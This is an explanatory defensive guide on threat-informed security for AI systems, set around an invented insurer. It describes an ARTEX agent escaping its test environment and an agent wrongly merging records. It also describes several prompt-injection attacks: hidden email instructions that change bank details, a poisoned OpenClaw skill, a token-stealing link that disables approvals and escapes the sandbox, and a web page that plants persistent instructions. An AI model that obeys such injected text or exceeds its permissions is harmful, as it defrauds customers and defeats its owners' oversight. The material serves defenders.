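# Threat-informed defence of AI systems: tracking vulnerabilities and rehearsing incident response

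## What is being defended, and the terms used

An AI-enabled system is a product or service that depends on a trained model, together with the software, data and credentials around the model. Attackers want money, data, computing power and further access to the network, as they do with any computer system, and many of their methods are old. The new risk is that the model reads text and acts on it, so a stranger who can get text to the model may be able to steer it. One way to protect such a system is threat-informed defence, which means choosing, building and testing defences based on what attackers actually do.

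### The parts of an AI-enabled system

Pellworth is an invented home insurer with 400,000 customers. Its website has a public chatbot that answers questions about policies and claims. Every question passes through a gateway, a program that routes requests to several models and holds the keys to them. Some of those models belong to outside providers, who charge by use. The others run on Pellworth's own model servers, a cluster of machines with expensive processors and software that loads a model and answers requests to it. Before a model replies, the system searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Pellworth also has an agent, a model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions. The agent reads customers' emails and can change their records, including the bank account that receives claim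 payments.

| Part | What it holds | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Customers' conversations; the standing instructions Pellworth wrote for the model | A way in that is open to anyone; leaked instructions or customer data |
| Gateway | Keys to every model; often a log of requests and answers | Use of the models at Pellworth's expense; the text of customers' questions |
| Model servers | The models themselves; requests in progress; processors; sometimes cloud credentials | Computing power to use or sell; copies of Pellworth's own models; a foothold inside the network |
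| Document store | Claims guidance, internal papers, correspondence | Confidential text; a place to plant text that a model will read later |
| Agent | Access to the customer database; permission to change it | Whatever the agent itself may do, such as redirecting a payment |

Attacks on model servers, one of the targets in the table, have already cost the servers' owners a great deal. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a case known as ShadowRay, which involved Ray, software that runs AI jobs across a cluster. One of Ray's interfaces accepted jobs without checking whether the sender had permission. Over seven months, unknown attackers used it to run their own jobs on other people's clusters, steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion,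 but they do not show how the figure was calculated.

Agents, by contrast, attract attackers because of what they can access. The US non-profit MITRE (2026) notes in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. An agent may also reach tools that no user can open directly. For example, an outsider who can't log in to Pellworth's customer database can still email the agent that has access to it.

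### Threat-informed defence and the compliance checklist

MITRE also runs the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research centre with 27 member organisations. The centre's *Our Mission* defines threat-informed defence as the systematic use of "a deep understanding of adversary tradecraft and technology" to improve defences, and divides it into three activities that feed one another in a continuous cycle.

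Cyber threat intelligence means finding out which attackers target organisations like one's own, and how they work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Three Dimensions of Threat-Informed Defense* says this work should produce a threat model, which describes the attacker behaviours that matter most to the organisation. Behaviours are more useful than indicators such as a list of hostile internet addresses, because attackers can change an address in minutes but find it hard to change how they work.

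Defensive measures are whatever the organisation then does to prevent, detect or limit those behaviours. They need not be technical, and can include a stricter policy, a different order of patching or a training course.

Testing and evaluation means imitating attackers' behaviour against one's own systems to see whether the defensive measures work. At Pellworth, the intelligence might be a report that attackers hide instructions in emails that agents read, and the measure might be a rule that a member of staff must approve every change of bank account. To test the rule, a colleague would send the agent such an email and check whether the account number changes without approval.

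*From Insight to Impact* (Cunningham and Valenzuela, 2026) describes INFORM, a self-assessment offered by the Center. It gives defensive measures 40% of the weight, intelligence 35% and testing 25%. These weights are the Center's judgement, not a measurement, but giving the most weight to defensive measures is sensible because intelligence protects nobody unless someone acts on it.

Many organisations start instead from a compliance checklist. According to *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026), a study of the scripts that set up servers, a standards body typically publishes a list of controls, each with a requirement, a way to audit it and steps to fix a failure. A scanning tool checks the system against the list, and a system that fails cannot go into production. The study also warns that compliance with a framework does not guarantee security. A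 checklist establishes that certain controls are present. A system can pass it and still fail a threat-informed test, which establishes whether a certain attack works, or the reverse. In the ShadowRay case, security scans left out the missing permission check because people were still disputing whether it was a vulnerability or a feature, so a cluster could have passed a scan while it was open to attack.

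Defenders still need the checklist, because passwords, patches and backups matter whether or not anyone has published a report about the attackers who exploit their absence. The Center says that threat-informed defence supplements a baseline security programme rather than replacing it. The two can also be used together. A commentary in SC Media notes that attacker behaviours are few enough for a team to map them to the controls in standards such as NIST 800-53 and so find the gaps.

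The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *What is Threat-Informed Defense?* recommends grounding strategy in what has happened rather than what could happen. This works less well for AI than for older technology, because the record of attacks on agents is short and much of it consists of researchers' demonstrations. A team therefore needs to know how good the evidence for each attack is.

### How ATLAS describes an attack

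ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as gaining access, stealing credentials or removing data; the July 2026 release lists 16. A technique is a way to reach such a goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation is a measure against techniques, such as requiring a person to approve an agent's action before it is taken. A case study breaks one real attack or demonstration into numbered steps and assigns a tactic and a technique to each.

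The catalogue grows quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies as of September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a single project with the Center's members, whose latest phase ended in April 2026, helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. It also reports that MITRE now publishes a release every month. A team using a copy of the list made last year is therefore working from an outdated version.

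Here is one complete entry, with its description in paraphrase. It covers indirect prompt injection, the attack in the Pellworth email test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0051.001 |
| Name | Indirect (a sub-technique of AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection) |
| Description | An attacker places instructions in a separate source that the model takes in, such as text or multimedia from a database or website. The instructions may be hidden or disguised so that the user does not notice them. The attacker may want a foothold in the system, or may be targeting its unwitting user. |
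| Platforms | Generative AI; agentic AI |
| Maturity | Demonstrated |
| ATT&CK counterpart | None |
| References | None |
| Created; last modified | 25 October 2023; 27 May 2026 |

The maturity field grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise (a planned attack by friendly testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Prompt injection as a whole is graded "Realized", but its indirect form is still graded "Demonstrated".

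Pellworth should not take much comfort from that, because the grades can lag behind events. ATLAS grades phishing with deepfakes as only Feasible, although the same entry cites several reported frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A low grade may only mean that nobody has revised the entry, though a high grade is still good evidence that a threat is real.

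Case studies should be read with the same care. One follows a researcher who found hundreds of control panels for ClawdBot, an AI agent, exposed on the public internet. Its ten steps start with the search for targets and go on to a misconfigured proxy, a settings file with unencrypted keys for a model provider and several messaging services, and commands run with full administrator rights. The researcher could have taken the last three steps, which include stealing private conversations and impersonating the user, but did not. A prompt that the researcher typed directly into the control panel is labelled indirect injection, which does not fit the definition above. People assign these labels, so anyone relying on one should also read the description beside it.

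ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's much larger catalogue of attacker behaviour against computer systems generally. Colter and colleagues call the two complementary. Of the 16 ATLAS tactics, 14 carry the number of an ATT&CK tactic. The exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as poisoning a model or training a substitute to practise on. Some techniques also correspond. For example, exploiting a public-facing application is AML.T0049 in ATLAS and T1190 in ATT&CK. ATT&CK may be enough to describe what an intruder does when breaking into Pellworth's gateway through a software flaw and copying the keys, but the team needs ATLAS to describe the email that makes the agent act against its owner.

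That division is becoming less neat. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK came out on 13 October 2026 and added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to the part that covers company networks, which now has 227 techniques. Searching both catalogues therefore makes sense.

### Terms for software flaws and rehearsals

A CVE is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability, so suppliers, scanning tools and security teams can all refer to the same flaw. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, but does not measure how likely anyone is to exploit it. The KEV catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), partly fills that gap by listing vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. All three deal with flaws in software that many organisations may share. If Pellworth gives its agent more access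 than the job requires, that mistake has no CVE and will not appear in the KEV catalogue.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which the people responsible work through an invented incident without touching a live system. CISA ran two on AI incidents in 2024 and planned to put the lessons into a playbook for government and industry, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

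### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

That playbook contains CISA's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the US standards institute NIST, reproduces it. The definition covers an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any other system that the AI system enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. A near miss can therefore count, and so can damage to the customer database behind Pellworth's agent.

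The definition leaves out harm that involves no such compromise. For example, a chatbot can mislead a customer by inventing a policy term without anyone having broken into the system. Raunak and Cihon propose a second category, AI-induced incidents, for harm that comes from the development, use or malfunction of AI. This category includes both people who misuse a model to do harm and models that go wrong on their own. For a company that has to respond, it is more practical to treat compromise, misuse and malfunction as three separate cases.

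An attack on an AI system is one in which the system is the target. For example, someone emails Pellworth's agent a hidden instruction, and the agent changes a bank account. CISA's definition covers this kind of attack, and ATLAS describes it.

In an attack carried out with AI, the model is the attacker's tool and the target can be anything. Suppose a criminal has a model write malware and uses it on Pellworth's payroll server. Pellworth's own AI plays no part, and the ordinary response plan applies. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69% had used its models to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and only 6.5% had used them to move through a network after breaking in. Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail about, so the percentages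 don't describe attackers at large.

The study also shows that the number of techniques an actor uses is a limited measure of how dangerous it is. The most dangerous actor used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used. It stood out because it used an AI agent that chained the steps together with little human help, and the version of ATT&CK that Guru and colleagues used had no identifier for that.

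The third case has no attacker. Pellworth's agent, told to tidy up duplicate records, merges two customers who share a name and sends one of them the other's claim payment. The database is now wrong, which looks like a loss of integrity, but the agent used permissions that Pellworth had given it. Whether it acted "without lawful authority" is debatable, and NIST's category of malfunction fits better. Pellworth has to stop its own software and repair the records, since blocking outside addresses will not help.

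In the first hour, the staff may not know whether a hidden instruction or a plain error put a wrong bank account in the record, because the result looks the same. To tell which it was, they need logs of what the agent read before it acted. ATLAS recommends recording an agent's intermediate steps, data access, tool use and identity, as well as the model's inputs and outputs. If Pellworth kept only the final change to the customer's record, it may never find out whether it was attacked.

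## Collecting intelligence about attacks on AI systems

Pellworth's logs only record what happened at Pellworth, so its security team has to learn about attacks on other companies from what outsiders publish. The team has three people and cannot follow everything. The sources below therefore start with those that name a product and a fix, which the team can act on within the hour. The sources at the end need more of an analyst's time, or membership fees and trusted contacts.

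### Which sources to adopt first

| Order | Source | What it reports | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists of exploited vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers have used | Days or weeks after the first attacks | Flaws without a CVE; an organisation's own mistakes |
| 2 | Maintainers' advisories | Flaws in one product, with the corrected version | None, or some weeks after the fix | Whether anyone is exploiting the flaw |
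| 3 | ATLAS updates and shared incidents | Attackers' methods | A month or more | Attacks that nobody has written up |
| 4 | Decoy servers and internet scans | Attacks on exposed servers | Hours or days | Attacks on a chosen company, or by email |
| 5 | Model developers and cloud companies | Campaigns across many customers | Days to a year | Activity on anyone else's service |
| 6 | Sector sharing groups | Attacks on similar companies | Depends on the members | Incidents that members keep quiet |

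CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue only if it has a CVE, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and owners of affected systems can act on it, usually by installing an update. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, marks exploited flaws in its own vulnerability database. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, keeps a longer list than CISA's and has a commercial interest in making it long.

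An entry on such a list is good evidence, but it may come late. One flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents and other AI workflows, gave attackers access to other users' workflows. According to ThreatCluster's *Langflow IDOR Exploit and Critical Vulnerabilities Targeting AI Platforms* (2026), attackers began exploiting it on 25 June 2026 and CISA listed it on 7 July, 12 days later. The flaw had only a moderate CVSS score, so a team that patched in order of severity would have fixed it even later.

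Someone should check the KEV catalogue every day. Focused Hunts' *Last Week in Threats* (2026) counted ten additions in the week to 1 November. When it came out on 2 November, CISA's deadlines for federal agencies had passed for four of them. The deadlines don't bind Pellworth, but a very short one suggests urgency.

Advisories often arrive sooner because they come from the people who fix the flaw, but attackers read them too. In March 2026 Langflow published an advisory about a flaw that let outsiders run commands without logging in, and the security company Sysdig saw the first attacks about 20 hours later, according to VPNCentral's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours*. Pellworth should subscribe to the advisories for every AI product it runs and send them to an inbox that somebody reads at weekends.

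Some maintainers release the fix first and explain it later. A note published alongside Duncan's *Macfinger ClickFix campaign sends DownTheDRAIN infostealer for macOS* gives the dates for GPUStack, which manages processor clusters for AI work. The fixed version came out at the end of June 2026, the flaw became public at the end of July, and the CVE followed on 4 November. Teams that searched by CVE would have found nothing for three months after the flaw became public, while those that installed new releases promptly would have had the fix before most attackers knew about the flaw.

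ATLAS comes third because it describes attack methods, and someone has to work out how each applies to Pellworth. Cunningham and Dotter report that by May 2026 the Secure AI project had contributed more than ten new mitigations and more than 20 case studies, in addition to the 45 or more techniques and sub-techniques. Some of these were probably already in the September 2025 totals, so adding the two sets would overstate the catalogue's size. The project also produced the first ATLAS rapid response report, a format meant to get analysis of a major AI incident to defenders faster. The 16 contributors that Cunningham and Dotter thank are mostly banks, technology companies and security firms, so the catalogue may reflect their problems better than those of a small insurer.

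MITRE also runs a scheme in which contributors share anonymised accounts of real AI incidents. These accounts could correct the catalogue's reliance on researchers' demonstrations, but only if companies submit their incidents.

A honeypot is a decoy server that imitates a real one and records the attacks it receives. It can detect an attack before anyone has published the flaw it exploits. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* describes such an attack on 24 September 2026 against a Citrix gateway, which is network equipment with no AI in it. GreyNoise, which sells the detection system, says the system labelled the activity malicious within seconds.

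Pellworth can benefit from decoys without running its own. Shadowserver, the non-profit that published *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), scans the internet every day, runs a worldwide network of decoys and shares the results in free daily reports. But decoys mostly attract people who try every server they can find. They don't receive fraudulent insurance claims with hidden instructions, so decoy figures can't be used to estimate how often such claims are sent.

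Model developers can see evidence of attacks that nobody else can. Tenable recounts an Anthropic report about a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's model to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Unlike the victims, Anthropic could see how the group directed the model. But a developer sees nothing when attackers run another developer's model on their own machines, and it chooses which cases to publish.

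Cloud companies have a similar view of their own customers, but publish at very different speeds. Microsoft described the campaign examined below eight days after it first saw the attacker's address in use. Its annual *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026, which ended before the tool used in that campaign existed. The annual report is useful for planning a budget but not for deciding what to look for this week.

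Companies in the same industry exchange warnings in confidence through sector groups. The main one in financial services is FS-ISAC. A team gets little from such a group until it can act on warnings and offer something in return, so these groups come last. Pellworth has a good reason to join sooner once its agent handles live claims, because a fraudster who finds an email that works on one insurer's agent will probably try it on another's.

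### What attackers want from AI systems

Much of the recent evidence comes from attacks on Langflow servers, and it suggests that keys are a main target. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* reports that VulnCheck's decoys in the UK recorded more than 50 attempts within hours on 30 August 2026, and more than 360 by 1 September. The attackers looked for Langflow's signing key and administrator credentials, Amazon cloud secrets, OpenAI keys and administrators' remote-login keys. All this traffic came from only about 20 addresses, mostly in Russia, so there were far fewer attackers than attempts.

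The flaw they used had been public since 9 January, nearly eight months earlier. Together with the 20 hours in the March case, this shows that leaving a server unpatched is unsafe even when the first few weeks after an advisory are quiet.

A stolen cloud key can give attackers access to much more than a stolen key to a model provider can. VPNCentral's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* describes attackers who stole AWS keys from Langflow servers and had software to use the hijacked machines to collect more credentials.

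Other attackers want the computing power. VulnCheck saw two attackers target the same software, one to get credentials and the other to expand a cryptomining operation. Microsoft's researchers found both aims in attacks on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) reports that the attackers on LiteLLM also took steps to keep their access.

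Some attackers break into an AI server only to reach other systems. Penta Security's *Langflow Flaw Used by JadePuffer in AI Ransomware Attack* describes an attacker, JadePuffer, whose AI agent broke into a Langflow server, collected credentials there and used them to reach a production server. The agent then deleted parts of a database and encrypted 1,342 configuration items for ransom. A Langflow server that Pellworth considers an experiment with nothing valuable on it could still give an attacker this kind of access if it holds a password to another system.

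Scanning figures need more caution because they show interest, not break-ins. Focused Hunts counted 2,130 addresses probing model endpoints, where a model accepts requests, in the week to 1 November 2026. Its count of 1,760 for the previous week was for endpoints that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools, so the two figures are not comparable.

The security blog mbgsec reports that someone mapping exposed model endpoints sent about 80,000 requests to decoys. It quotes an assessment that a professional was building a list of targets, which is plausible because the infrastructure overlapped with earlier scanning for known flaws. The blog also calls this the first public confirmation that a threat actor was targeting AI systems, which is wrong because the ShadowRay campaign was public in 2024.

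Attackers do not need a large operation to find exposed servers. BeyondMachines reports that in 2025 the scanning company Censys counted about 466 Langflow servers visible on the internet, few enough that one person with a script could try them all in an afternoon.

### One campaign, from the report to the logs

*Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets*, which Microsoft published on 5 November 2026, describes how attackers searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for leaked OAuth application secrets. Such a secret works as a password for a program instead of a person. If a developer publishes code with the secret still in it, anyone who finds it can sign in as that program. In these attacks, AI agents signed in and then did whatever the program had permission to do.

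The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing security by breaking in. An operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a GitHub user published the tool on 26 July 2026 and that attackers adopted it within weeks. After CrowdStrike reported a break-in at a South Korean finance company in October, the tool's author closed the source, but by then other users had made more than 12,000 copies.

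Microsoft runs the service that the attackers signed in to. Zorz reports that Microsoft had seen this activity since August, and that the attackers took stored passwords, storage keys and keys to AI services. One agent took a victim's data just five minutes after starting its GitHub search. Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that from 28 October Microsoft saw sign-ins from a single internet address using working application credentials.

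Todyl, a security company, published its own account a day before Microsoft did. *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attacker tried 45 application identities at about 18 organisations, and that at least 33 of the identities worked. The working identities gave access to 27 organisations, because some belonged to managed service providers, which run computer systems for their clients. The attacker downloaded 81 files and gained access to about 2,300 mailbox items.

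Pellworth can take the sign-ins as established, because two companies reported them and Microsoft says that the two sets of activity overlap and share an address. Todyl also believes that one person was responsible, working through a stockpile of stolen credentials from a rented server. That is less certain, because several people can use one server and Microsoft refers to "threat actors" in the plural.

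Knowing which tool was used doesn't identify the attacker either. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet. Some of its users aren't criminals. Zorz describes a researcher whose ARTEX agent escaped from a test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for developers. WorkOS said this was unintended.

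Estimates of how many people run ARTEX vary widely. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed consoles, counted by address. Shadowserver found about 4,200 exposed attack tools of all kinds on 23 November, of which ARTEX usually made up around 70%, or roughly 2,900. The higher figure probably counts addresses over several weeks, while the lower one is for a single day. Few of the machines running these attack tools appeared as attackers in Shadowserver's data, with its decoys recording traffic from just over 80 such addresses between 9 and 23 November.

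Suppose Pellworth's gateway uses an application identity in Microsoft's cloud to reach a model there. To check whether Pellworth is exposed, the team should list every such identity, with its permissions and the date its secret expires. It should then search public code for those secrets, including contractors' accounts and old versions of files, because a secret deleted from the current version remains in the history. Pellworth's managed service provider has to do the same, since the attacker could reach clients through a provider's credentials.

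Leaks of this kind are common. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid. If Pellworth finds one of its own, it should cancel the secret before it investigates the logs, because an attacker may need only five minutes to use it.

**What to look for in the logs.** The two articles by Jones contain enough detail for a first search:

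- sign-ins by an application from an address it has never used, starting with the address in the reports;
- bursts of about 24 sign-ins within 10 seconds, or retries at fixed intervals of 11 seconds;
- shell commands inside the user agent, the text with which a program identifies itself to a server;
- unusual reads from Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys, or from storage accounts;
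- attempts to take authentication tokens from web applications, and use of AI services that nobody at Pellworth can explain.

Todyl also found that scripts made about 95% of the sign-ins. A scripted sign-in is poor evidence of an attack at Pellworth, whose own applications sign in by script all day. A new address combined with unusual timing is much better evidence. The attackers' address alone will soon be useless for catching new attacks, though it is still worth searching for in old logs.

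The search should go back to August, when Microsoft first saw the activity, not just to 28 October. If Pellworth keeps sign-in logs for 30 days and starts searching on 6 November, the logs will go back only to 7 October. It should then conclude that it found no sign of the activity since 7 October, not that it was unaffected.

The team should also look up the address in data from VulnCheck's and Shadowserver's decoy servers. If the address has been attacking Langflow servers, cancelling leaked secrets deals with only one of the attacker's ways in, and Pellworth has to check any Langflow server it runs.

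### Sharing in return

Suppose the search finds two sign-ins from the reported address. Other companies could use that information, and CISA's AI playbook sets out how to share it voluntarily. The playbook has checklists of what to send routinely and what to send after an incident or the discovery of a vulnerability. For an incident, the useful details include what happened, when and how the team noticed, which AI system it affected, and technical traces such as addresses. Pellworth should send what it knows promptly and correct it later, because an address becomes less useful within days.

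Each message should carry a marking from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that tells recipients how widely they may share it. The markings rely on trust and have no legal force of their own.

| Marking | Who may see it | Example from Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who received it | Suspicions about a named contractor |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation, where people need to know | Details of a weakness that Pellworth has not yet fixed |
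| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where people need to know | A warning to the managed service provider |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The wording of a fraudulent email, for other insurers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The attacker's address and the timing of the sign-ins |

Lawyers often hold such messages back for fear of lawsuits. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove that fear. It protects companies from liability for sharing "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, as long as they follow its rules. A company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. When it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel to keep the protection.

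AI logs make the rule on personal information harder to follow. A log of what Pellworth's agent read may contain the attacker's instruction hidden inside a real customer's letter about a burst pipe. Pellworth can share the instruction, but must first remove the customer's name and policy number. The act also deals with security threats, so it probably doesn't cover a report that the agent merged two customers' records by mistake.

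The act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, Congress revived it that November, and a later extension keeps it in force until 30 September 2026. Before Pellworth shares anything after that date, its lawyers need to confirm that a further renewal is in force. Without one, Pellworth can still share information but loses the act's special protection, and the safest things to send are those that contain no customer data, such as the attacker's address and the 11-second retries.

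## Turning threat reports into a ranked list of defences

Pellworth's team now has more reports than it can act on. It needs a short, ranked list of defences, with a reason for each that the finance director can follow. ATLAS helps by linking techniques to mitigations, but someone at Pellworth still has to decide which techniques apply and how much each one matters.

### The procedure

1. Describe the system: its parts, what each one reads, what it can change and which credentials it holds.
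2. Select the techniques that could work against it, and write down why the others could not.
3. Weight each technique by the evidence that attackers use it.
4. List the mitigations for each technique, and add up the weights that each mitigation covers.
5. Find the gaps, meaning techniques with no mitigation or only a weak one.
6. Test the chosen defences by imitating the attack.
7. Repeat when the system, the model or the catalogue changes.

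The system description can be short. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft maintained by the open-source agent's community, starts by listing the components: the program that runs the agent, the gateway, the connections to messaging services and the add-on marketplace. It then uses data flow diagrams and ATLAS to identify the threats.

### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot and Moltbot, is an assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging accounts. In February, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of four attacks on it, dated between 25 January and 3 February. Pellworth doesn't use OpenClaw, but its own agent has the same weaknesses. It reads text from strangers, holds credentials and can act without human approval.

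In the case described earlier, a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels, some with no login. Owners can prevent this by keeping the panels off the public internet and keys out of unencrypted settings files.

The same researcher then published a poisoned skill, which is an add-on that teaches the agent a new task. Hidden instructions in the skill made the agent run a command that contacted the researcher's server. According to MITRE's ATLAS entry, 16 users ran the skill in its first eight hours. MITRE's investigation also reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, a count the researcher inflated with a script. The agent asked for permission before running the command, but the web address in it looked like the marketplace's own, so users could easily approve it. The researcher only warned these users, but Trellix's *When Agents Go Rogue* describes real attacks through the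 same marketplace in January and February.

The one-click attack exploited a software flaw, CVE-2026-25253. depthfirst, which sells code-scanning tools, explains in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) that OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from a link and immediately sent that gateway the user's access token. Anyone who could get a user to open a link could steal the token. The attacker's web page then used the victim's browser to reach OpenClaw, switched off its requests for approval, moved the agent out of its sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits damage) and ran commands on the machine. GitLab points out that an installation that accepted connections only from its own machine was still vulnerable, because the victim's browser made the connection.

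Every version up to 2026.1.24-1 has the flaw. The fix makes OpenClaw ask the user before it connects to a new gateway. Owners should upgrade and replace any token that may have leaked, since upgrading may not cancel a stolen token.

The flaw was severe, but there was little sign that criminals used it. In its assessment of 3 February, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), CISA found a working demonstration of the attack and rated its technical impact "total", but judged that attackers could not automate it. In spring 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) listed a CVSS score of 8.8. The flaw was not in the KEV catalogue, and its EPSS score, an estimate of the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days, was below 1%.

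In the last case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer took lasting control of an agent, OpenClaw, through a web page. When a user asked OpenClaw to summarise the page, hidden text on it imitated the markers that separate web content from the user's messages. The model treated the text as a request from the user and ran a script. The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw reads into every new conversation. After that, a simple greeting made the agent fetch tasks from the researchers' server and carry them out. A responder would have had to find the altered file and restore it, because starting a new conversation would not have removed the attacker.

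### New techniques, common techniques and real ones

MITRE says the investigation uncovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its table does not mark which seven. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* names two techniques added to the catalogue that month, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Escape to Host. Context poisoning and changes to an agent's configuration are presumably not among the seven, because MITRE had added both by September 2025. "Unique" is too strong, because according to the investigation all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere.

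Common techniques matter more than new ones when choosing defences. MITRE lists prompt injection (direct and indirect), tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration as the most common. In the ATLAS entries, prompt injection and tool invocation each appear in three of the four cases, and configuration changes in two. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls such techniques chokepoints that adversaries rely on. But four cases are very few, and one researcher was behind two of them.

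A more serious objection is that no adversary took part in the four cases. ATLAS labels them all "Exercise", the label it gives 47 of the 63 case studies numbered 5 to 67 in its July 2026 release. It labels the other 16 "Incident", and some of those did little harm. In one, somebody planted instructions in Amazon's coding assistant to wipe users' files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped the code from running.

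Exercises can show that an attack works, but not how often criminals try it. Pellworth should still count them, because some tested systems very similar to its own. Researchers at Zenity built a customer service agent that read an email inbox, then used prompt injection to make it send out private customer data. Microsoft, whose software the agent ran on, fixed the problem, but MITRE warns that other prompts may still work.

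At least one real incident also resembles Pellworth's position. Someone published a connector for the email service Postmark, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that secretly sent them a copy of every outgoing email. An attack that has already happened to other companies deserves more weight than one that researchers have only demonstrated, and ATLAS's maturity grades offer a rough way to assign that weight.

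### Scoring the mitigations

MITRE's investigation lists 14 techniques with their maturity grades and mitigations. Where a grade or list of mitigations spans two rows in the original, the table below applies it to both. The last column is Pellworth's own selection. Pellworth's agent does not open web pages and cannot run commands on its machine, which rules out three techniques.

| Technique | Maturity | Mitigations in February 2026 | Applies at Pellworth |
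|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt smuggling through a public-facing application | Demonstrated | Guardrails; untrusted-data rule | Yes |
| Drive-by compromise | Demonstrated | Guardrails; untrusted-data rule; privileged-agent permissions; single-user permissions | No |
| Supply chain compromise: software | Realized | Tool permissions | Yes |
| Supply chain compromise: model | Realized | Access control for stored models | Yes |
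| Malicious link | Demonstrated | Still under investigation | No |
| Prompt injection | Demonstrated | Guardrails; untrusted-data rule | Yes |
| Context poisoning | Demonstrated | Guardrails; logging; memory hardening; segmentation; privileged-agent permissions; single-user permissions | Yes |
| Escape to host | Demonstrated | Still under investigation | No |
| Changing the agent's configuration | Demonstrated | Still under investigation | Yes |
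| Harvesting credentials through tools | Demonstrated | Tool permissions; privileged-agent permissions; single-user permissions | Yes |
| Credentials from the agent's configuration | Demonstrated | Tool permissions; privileged-agent permissions; single-user permissions | Yes |
| Data from AI services | Demonstrated | Human approval | Yes |
| Stealing data through a tool | Realized | Human approval; guardrails; untrusted-data rule | Yes |
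| Destroying data through a tool | Demonstrated | Tool permissions; guardrails; untrusted-data rule; human approval | Yes |

A mitigation's score is the sum of the weights of the techniques it covers. In this example, a realized technique has a weight of two and a demonstrated one has a weight of one. These weights are an assumption. MITRE does not use them, and no data support the factor of two, so the next table also shows the scores with other weights.

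| Mitigation | What it means at Pellworth | All 14 techniques, realized ×2 | Pellworth's 11, realized ×2 | Pellworth's 11, equal weights | Pellworth's 11, realized ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Filters check text entering and leaving the model | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Untrusted-data rule | The agent can't use sensitive tools while it is handling a stranger's text | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Tool permissions | The database tool cannot delete records; the email tool writes only to addresses on file | 5 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
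| Human approval | A member of staff confirms risky actions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Privileged-agent permissions | An agent that serves many customers has a narrow account of its own | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
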